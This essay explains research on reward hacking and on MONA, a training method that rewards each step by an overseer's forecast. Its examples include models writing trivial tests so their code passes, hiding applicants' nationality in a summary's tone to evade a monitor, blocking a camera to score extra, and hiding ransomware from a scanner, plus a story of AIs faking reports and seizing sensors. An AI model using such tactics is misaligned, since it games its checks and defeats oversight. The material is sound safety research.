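In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers rebuilt simulators of a four-legged robot from recordings of it walking, then trained new control programs inside them. The simulators matched recordings that weren't used to build them, and at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. When the researchers tested the same programs with proper physics, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. None of the 10,000 recorded data points included a fall, so the simulators had not learned to simulate one, and training had steered the robot into movements far from those in the recordings. A simulator built from a funder's archive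 could fail in the same way on a kind of proposal that nobody had funded before.

Simulated people have similar weaknesses. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method related to hindsight simulation, in which a language model plays the user for the next few turns to score a reply. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether such training helps real people. An assistant trained against a role-playing model raised its score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 people, users preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the resulting assistant 58% of the time. A larger role-playing model made no significant difference, but a larger simulator trained on real messages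 did. Records of real behaviour therefore mattered more than a more capable simulator, and no such records exist for year fifteen of a new kind of grant.

Simulated users can also hide the kind of problem that OpenAI ran into. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that the user's and the model's sycophancy reinforced each other in real conversations, but that in simulated ones the model became less sycophantic when the user became more so. An overseer that watched only simulated conversations would miss the escalation.

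Varying the simulator helps. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that agents trained against a very predictable simulated user kept scoring well with that user while getting worse with others, and that a more random user made training more robust. But simulators built from the same records have the same gaps, so varying them helps less when the future is unlike anything in those records.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the behaviour whose simulated value differs most from its real value. The simulator then learns to close that gap. This suits robots because a real test takes minutes, but a funder would have to wait fifteen years to learn the real value of one grant and correct the simulator. This delay is separate from Google DeepMind's objection to hindsight feedback, which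 is to using results as a reward at all.

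## When is it safer to reward predicted outcomes than observed ones?

Rewarding predicted outcomes is safer when a system could spend several steps arranging for the observed results to look good. Observed outcomes are the better reward when nobody can fake them and they arrive soon, as in a game of Go. In experiments at Google DeepMind, ordinary training taught systems to cheat, and rewarding each step by how well an overseer expected it to turn out prevented this. The experiments were small, though, and the method doesn't stop a system from taking a single action that looks better than it is.

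### A world that judges by results

A 2021 short story by Christiano shows how hindsight can mislead. In it, AI systems run factories, manage investments and plan the defence of cities. People no longer understand why one factory design or investment is better than another, so they judge by results, such as the money in their accounts or the safety of their cities in war games.

Some of the systems fake the results. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when trying to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from it look reassuring.

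People respond by judging over longer periods. If a fund turns out to be a fraud, the system that chose it gets a large penalty, and if someone corrects an audit, the corrected figures count. Satellites and hundreds of extra cameras make the reports harder to fake. This works for a long time, because the systems avoid fraud that people would eventually recognise. But each system still looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, and preventing the discovery of harm achieves that as well as preventing the harm. In the end the systems seize the sensors and the data centres, and the reports stay perfect although the people are dead or powerless.

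Suppose a system could fake a successful grant in 100 ways. Sixty would come to light within a year, another 30 within fifteen years, and 10 never. A funder that scores grants after one year rewards 40 of these fakes, and one that waits fifteen years rewards only 10. Waiting helps, but no later evidence will expose the remaining 10, and training will favour them if they take less effort than real success. Faking may be unlikely to take less effort when a drug has to keep patients alive, but a system could more easily fake an improvement in the questions a field asks.

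Christiano did not expect events to go exactly this way. In the story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. The story also assumes that the systems keep trying to make things look good to people, and he thought systems with other aims would probably cause trouble sooner. People in the story can improve their sensors only by anticipating new problems, and they cannot do that fast enough.

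### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method designed to rely on anticipated outcomes. The model is trained at each step only on that step's reward, but the overseer who sets the reward considers the step's likely long-term effects.

The method targets cheating that needs more than one step, which Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. Suppose a system advises the funder to hire a particular evaluation firm, then spends years recommending grants that this firm tends to mark generously. Hiring the firm earns no marks by itself, and the later recommendations would score badly with another firm. By contrast, a false claim in one proposal would be single-step reward hacking.

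Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the plan because it gives the early step credit for the later marks. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r_i + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right]$$

MONA drops the sum and puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

$$r = r_I + r_A$$

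Here $r_I$ is the immediate reward and $r_A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The officer scores the hiring advice on the day it is given, by whether the firm seems a good choice, and the firm's later marks never affect that score.

The overseer can put a lot of work into deciding whether to approve an action, for example by commissioning a research project. The system can also explain why its action is a good idea, although that gives it another way to make a bad action look good. The approval must not depend on what happened after the system acted. A system trained this way can still carry out plans that last for years, as long as the overseer understands the purpose of each step.

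Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Amplified oversight widens this area by helping people evaluate more strategies. MONA instead removes the reward for using strategies outside it, so it could help even when the overseer would not notice cheating.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem behind MONA uses a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. A decision carries an incentive to control something if arrows lead from the decision, through that thing, to a reward that training counts towards the decision. In ordinary training, such a path runs from hiring the evaluation firm, through the firm's presence in later years, to the marks it gives. With MONA, the later marks don't count towards the hiring decision, so this path no longer ends at a reward that counts.

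An agent's action $a_i$ directly affects the state $s_i$. An ordinary agent taking that action has an incentive to control every state from $s_i$ to $s_T$ and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only $s_i$ and the rewards $r_I$ and $r_A$ at that step. The proof consists of checking which paths exist in the diagram.

Since $r_A$ is on the MONA agent's list, the system still gains by persuading the officer that the evaluation firm is excellent. The theorem is also about what training rewards, and the trained system may pursue something else. It could acquire long-term aims in another way, or take the first step of a cheat because that step looked sensible to the overseer.

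The paper also shows that MONA produces the best possible behaviour if the approval is exactly the future reward that behaviour would bring. A weaker condition is that the approval correctly predicts the future reward if a given expert took over after this step. The system then does at least as well as the expert in every situation. For example, an expert who habitually backs a safe grant worth 15, but correctly values a risky alternative at 20, would train a system to pick the risky one. Both results measure success by the immediate rewards $r_I$, added up over the whole task, so they are only as useful as those rewards.

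### Tests and loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. They gave both methods the same scores for each step, so the only difference was whether later scores counted towards earlier steps. Two of the settings lasted only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024 that is now several generations old.

In the programming setting, Gemini read a problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy checked that each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement during training.

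After about 500 rounds, ordinary training had taught the model to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's built-in sorting function, which scored 0.016 lower because of a penalty of 0.002 per character. Later in training, the cheating model wrote programs that always returned the same value. Its measured score was higher throughout this stage, but the MONA model did better on separate, thorough tests.

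In the loan setting, the model summarised an application and then decided from its own summary whether to accept it. The researchers invented the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

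A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. Ordinary training still produced nearly perfect decisions, with an average penalty below 0.002 out of 1, because the model had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. A Welsh applicant earning \$61,468 and spending \$61,113 a year had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed near the honest limit.

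This experiment gives little evidence that the monitor drove the model to hide nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model already avoided mentioning it before training. Reward flowing back from the loan decision was enough to produce the code.

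Another attempt failed to produce the cheating it was designed to study. Two models bid against each other in repeated auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways of signalling to each other but never settled on one.

### The camera and the boxes

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a toy world with more steps. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes towards a hole in the corner. It earns 1 for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes into the hole.

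Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the cheat takes 20. The rewards are

$$1 - 6 \times 0.01 = 0.94 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - 20 \times 0.01 = 1.80$$

An agent that maximizes total reward over the episode therefore learns to block the camera. For MONA, the researchers calculated approval from an ideal policy that puts in only one box, so the approval includes no reward for a second. A step towards the hole leaves five more steps and gets an approval of 0.95, while a step towards the camera leaves seven and gets 0.93. Subtracting the penalty for the step itself gives 0.94 and 0.92, so the agent heads for the hole.

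*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results that the original team released. Agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA agents never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The original team also applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and that agent unlearned the cheat about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the cheat.

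The approval in those runs came from a perfect forecast. The difference between a good and a bad step is only 0.02 in the example, so if each forecast had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.9, the better step would get the higher score only about 51% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues found that agents with poor forecasts needed to look more steps ahead themselves to complete the task. Looking further ahead also made cheating more likely, but even with large errors the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes, so an overseer who doesn't know how many steps a cheat needs would have to guess the horizon.

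### How results get back into the approval

The protection disappears if the overseer runs the later steps and bases the approval on their outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. A model that was frozen during training read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The learning model could no longer develop a code shared with its own later steps, but it quickly learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality anyway.

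The paper ranks six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | How cheating can enter |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the step helps | The step looks helpful but isn't |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the system carries on | The step looks useful but isn't |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor foresees a high score that comes from cheating |
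| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real | The system nudges the overseer into completing the cheat |
| Lets the system finish the task in a simulator | Any cheat that works in the simulator |
| Lets the system finish the task for real | Any cheat at all, as in ordinary training |

The safest option also restricts the system most, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting the step's usefulness will often be the best choice, since people can judge many plans they couldn't devise or carry out. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

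Overseers can relax the rule slightly for ordinary tasks. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explained the method in a blog post, also called *MONA*. When someone asked how it would work for an AI system that uses a computer, Shah recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which would catch simple errors such as clicking the wrong link. For a grant, the officer would see the signed contract but not the first year's results.

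### Accurate forecasts of the wrong thing

The stronger predictor in the table is the option closest to amplified evaluation, but it can lead an overseer to approve an output because of a signal the overseer doesn't know about. Suppose the lender runs a prediction market on how much reward each loan summary will lead to. Traders notice that the tone reveals the applicant's nationality, and they correctly price an honest summary at 0.4 and a coded one at close to 1. The overseer sees the higher price and approves the coded summary without knowing the reason for it.

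Better forecasting would make this worse, because the market predicts the recorded reward instead of what the lender wants. A funder would have the same problem with a market on whether its evaluation firm will call a grant a success, since traders would favour the grants that the firm overrates. A market on patients' survival would be better. But an ordinary market has to pay out on some record, so it can't directly forecast a goal that nobody records.

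A reader of the blog post objected that people often cannot interpret a market's price. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that when a market is the overseer, individual people can no longer be said to understand the system's strategy. An amplified officer has an advantage over a market if the assistants explain their forecast, because the officer can ask why a summary is worth so much. The officer should also ask the assistants how much good an action will do, not how well it will score.

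### When the overseer is learned

Real overseers will rarely have a perfect forecast, so Heath replaced the perfect forecast in Camera Dropbox with two small trained models. One predicted how likely a step was to belong to an intended run, the other predicted how likely it was to belong to a cheating run, and the difference between the two predictions was used as the approval. The best version never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when approval came from the perfect forecast.

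This is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, while the original runs took about a million, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might lead the agent to complete the task properly, or to find the cheat. Most of the results also come from a single run of each setup. The models learned from runs whose outcome the experimenter knew, but in practice an overseer may be unable to tell which past runs involved cheating.

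### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In some runs of the programming setting, the MONA model wrote a program that looked up each expected answer in a long list of special cases. The model did not settle on this strategy, but only because the length penalty outweighed the reward for such programs. Flattering answers and false claims are also single actions. For a funder, recommending a grant is one step even if its effects last fifteen years, so a convincing imitation of good work still earns as much reward as before.

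Farquhar and colleagues argue that the trade is still worthwhile because single actions are easier to judge. A designer can also make each step short enough that no single step does much damage. They admit that a suitable step for a strongly superhuman system might be very short, and nobody knows how short.

The method also loses good strategies that no overseer would foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Top players at first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder, but after the game they recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who scored each move as it was played would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

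AlphaGo could safely learn from results because the rules of Go define winning exactly. According to *VeriGate* (2026), which concerns training models to reason, rewards based on final results are reliable and hard to game when the program that checks them is trustworthy. An overseer with such a check and quick results has little reason to reward forecasts instead. Drug approval can be checked more reliably than a field's ability to ask good questions, but it takes years.

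For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA, but they warned against training a system to satisfy the monitor. In their example, a system that has to make money online starts sending emails with ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the malicious code. If ordinary training penalizes it for being caught, the system could learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the system gets no reward for compressing the code unless that seems useful to the overseer, even if the overseer has never thought about compressed code.

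### Scoring steps and scoring results

Researchers were scoring the steps of a solution before MONA. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits Uesato and colleagues (2022) with the terms "outcome-supervised" and "process-supervised" reward models. The first kind scores only the final answer, while the second scores each step of the reasoning. Uesato's team found that models trained only on final answers could learn to approximate step-by-step feedback.

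The usual purpose of scoring steps is to help a system find right answers faster. A long proof that fails gives no clue about which line was wrong, and a score for each line does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical reward for a step as the logarithm of the estimated probability that it is correct:

$$r_t = \log q(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

If the scorer is only 50% sure of an unusual but valid step, the penalty is about 0.69. If it is 95% sure of a wrong step that sounds familiar, the penalty is about 0.05. According to the textbook, a system may therefore learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

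A system scored on each step can still learn to cheat over many steps if training adds later scores to earlier ones. It learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score. The loan model did this, and every summary passed the monitor. Shah described MONA's main change as not passing rewards backwards in time, which is separate from the choice between scoring steps and scoring results. He confirmed that the idea came from Christiano, who in 2014 proposed agents that act on approval.

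Much recent work tries to keep step rewards from changing a system's best behaviour, whereas MONA needs them to change it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) sets out the conditions for leaving it unchanged, which require every action that is best for the step rewards to be best for the final outcome too. Potential-based shaping guarantees this by rewarding each step for the rise in some measure of progress. If there is no discounting and the measure has the same value at every possible end, each route collects the same total bonus. In the camera example, the cheat would still beat the honest route by $1.80 - 0.94 = 0.86$. Shaping of this kind is useful when the final reward is right, but it preserves the cheat when that reward is wrong.

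*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to learn the step scores from results, without paying people to label steps. The method works less well when final success depends only indirectly on whether each step is correct, as is normal for a fifteen-year grant. MONA rules out such scores because they would carry any flaw in the final reward back to the steps.

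### The case against short-sighted training

Ngo argued against short-sighted training in 2020, before MONA existed. His main objection was that it makes the overseer's job much harder. If an agent sends an email, an overseer using ordinary training can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and training will give the email its share of the credit. With short-sighted training, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its trainers had needed to understand the value of each move. He accepted, though, that feedback on plans lasting years or decades has to include predictions in any case.

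He also doubted that the change makes a system safer. For any approval score $M$, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. Suppose there is no discounting, and the overseer gives an action an approval score of 20 and would give the best action in the next state a score of 18. The equivalent reward is the difference, 2, and an agent that adds up such rewards ranks its actions exactly as the approval scores do. If a good approval score requires planning ahead, training on that score encourages planning ahead as much as ordinary training does.

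Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted the equivalence but replied that people make different mistakes with the two kinds of feedback. A small mistake in a reward can make a long, harmful plan score highest, as paying for the second box did, while a small mistake in one approval score leads to one bad step. This is a good reply for occasional mistakes but weaker for consistent ones. An officer who trusts the evaluation firm too much would approve hiring it, renewing its contract and giving it more work, because each step would look reasonable.

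Ngo's most worrying example is a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The overseer must judge the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. If the book will contain propaganda in favour of AI, an overseer who predicts it in enough detail in effect reads the propaganda, and may come to like the first paragraph more. An overseer who cannot predict the book in such detail avoids the propaganda but may be unable to tell a good novel from a bad one. Ngo thought that manipulation would need no more detail than most useful plans do. To build a rocket, for example, the overseer must know months ahead which bolts it will need.

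Shah proposed amplification to address the overseer's burden, since it is supposed to keep the overseer smarter than the system. Ngo agreed that the dispute depended on how amplification works in practice. For a fifteen-year grant, amplification is likely to help least with questions such as what health ministries will buy, where a more capable system might predict better than the officer.

The two agreed that short-sighted training need not produce a system that thinks short-term. Carlsmith similarly argues in *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to want things beyond the end of the episode (a single run at a training task), even when the episodes themselves are short. This concern applies to MONA because its approval is aimed at long-term results. The MONA team accepts the concern as reasonable, but its experiments could not test it because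 they were too small for such aims to develop.

### Foresight against simulated hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues also object to Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation, in which customers rate a chatbot's advice after seeing its simulated results. They accept that this method addresses flattery, a single-step cheat, but think that for future superhuman systems it would be safer to keep rewarding forecasts and use amplified oversight against such cheating.

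The loan experiment supports them where the system can influence whoever acts out the future. The frozen decision-maker read the system's summary, and the message hidden in it affected the result. The shopping simulation blocked only part of this influence, so the chatbot could still sell a customer the more expensive of two suitable dishwashers.

The objection is weaker when the system exploits the forecast itself. If the customer's own forecast set the approval, MONA would reward the false claim about 8K resolution, because the lie is a single action. The shopping simulation corrected it with a mediocre world model, whereas MONA would need a separate overseer to check the specifications. Simulated hindsight is therefore a reasonable choice for advice about facts that are already settled, provided the simulation reveals enough.

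For a fifteen-year grant, the simulation has no settled facts to reveal, and the system has many more steps to influence it. An officer could run a simulation that has no access to the system's own arguments, and treat the result as one piece of evidence. Approval would then depend on whether the officer understood why the grant should help. Neither team tested this combination.

Real results can also improve an officer's forecasts without becoming the system's reward. Results from grants that other people chose are the safest, because the system had no chance to arrange them. If the officer learns from the system's own grants, a fake that lasts ten years will teach the officer to approve more like it. The system would gain from this only through later approvals, which MONA does not count towards the step that produced the fake. But the officer would from then on look more favourably on any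 habit that the fake happened to reinforce, and the funder would need another ten years of results to find out.
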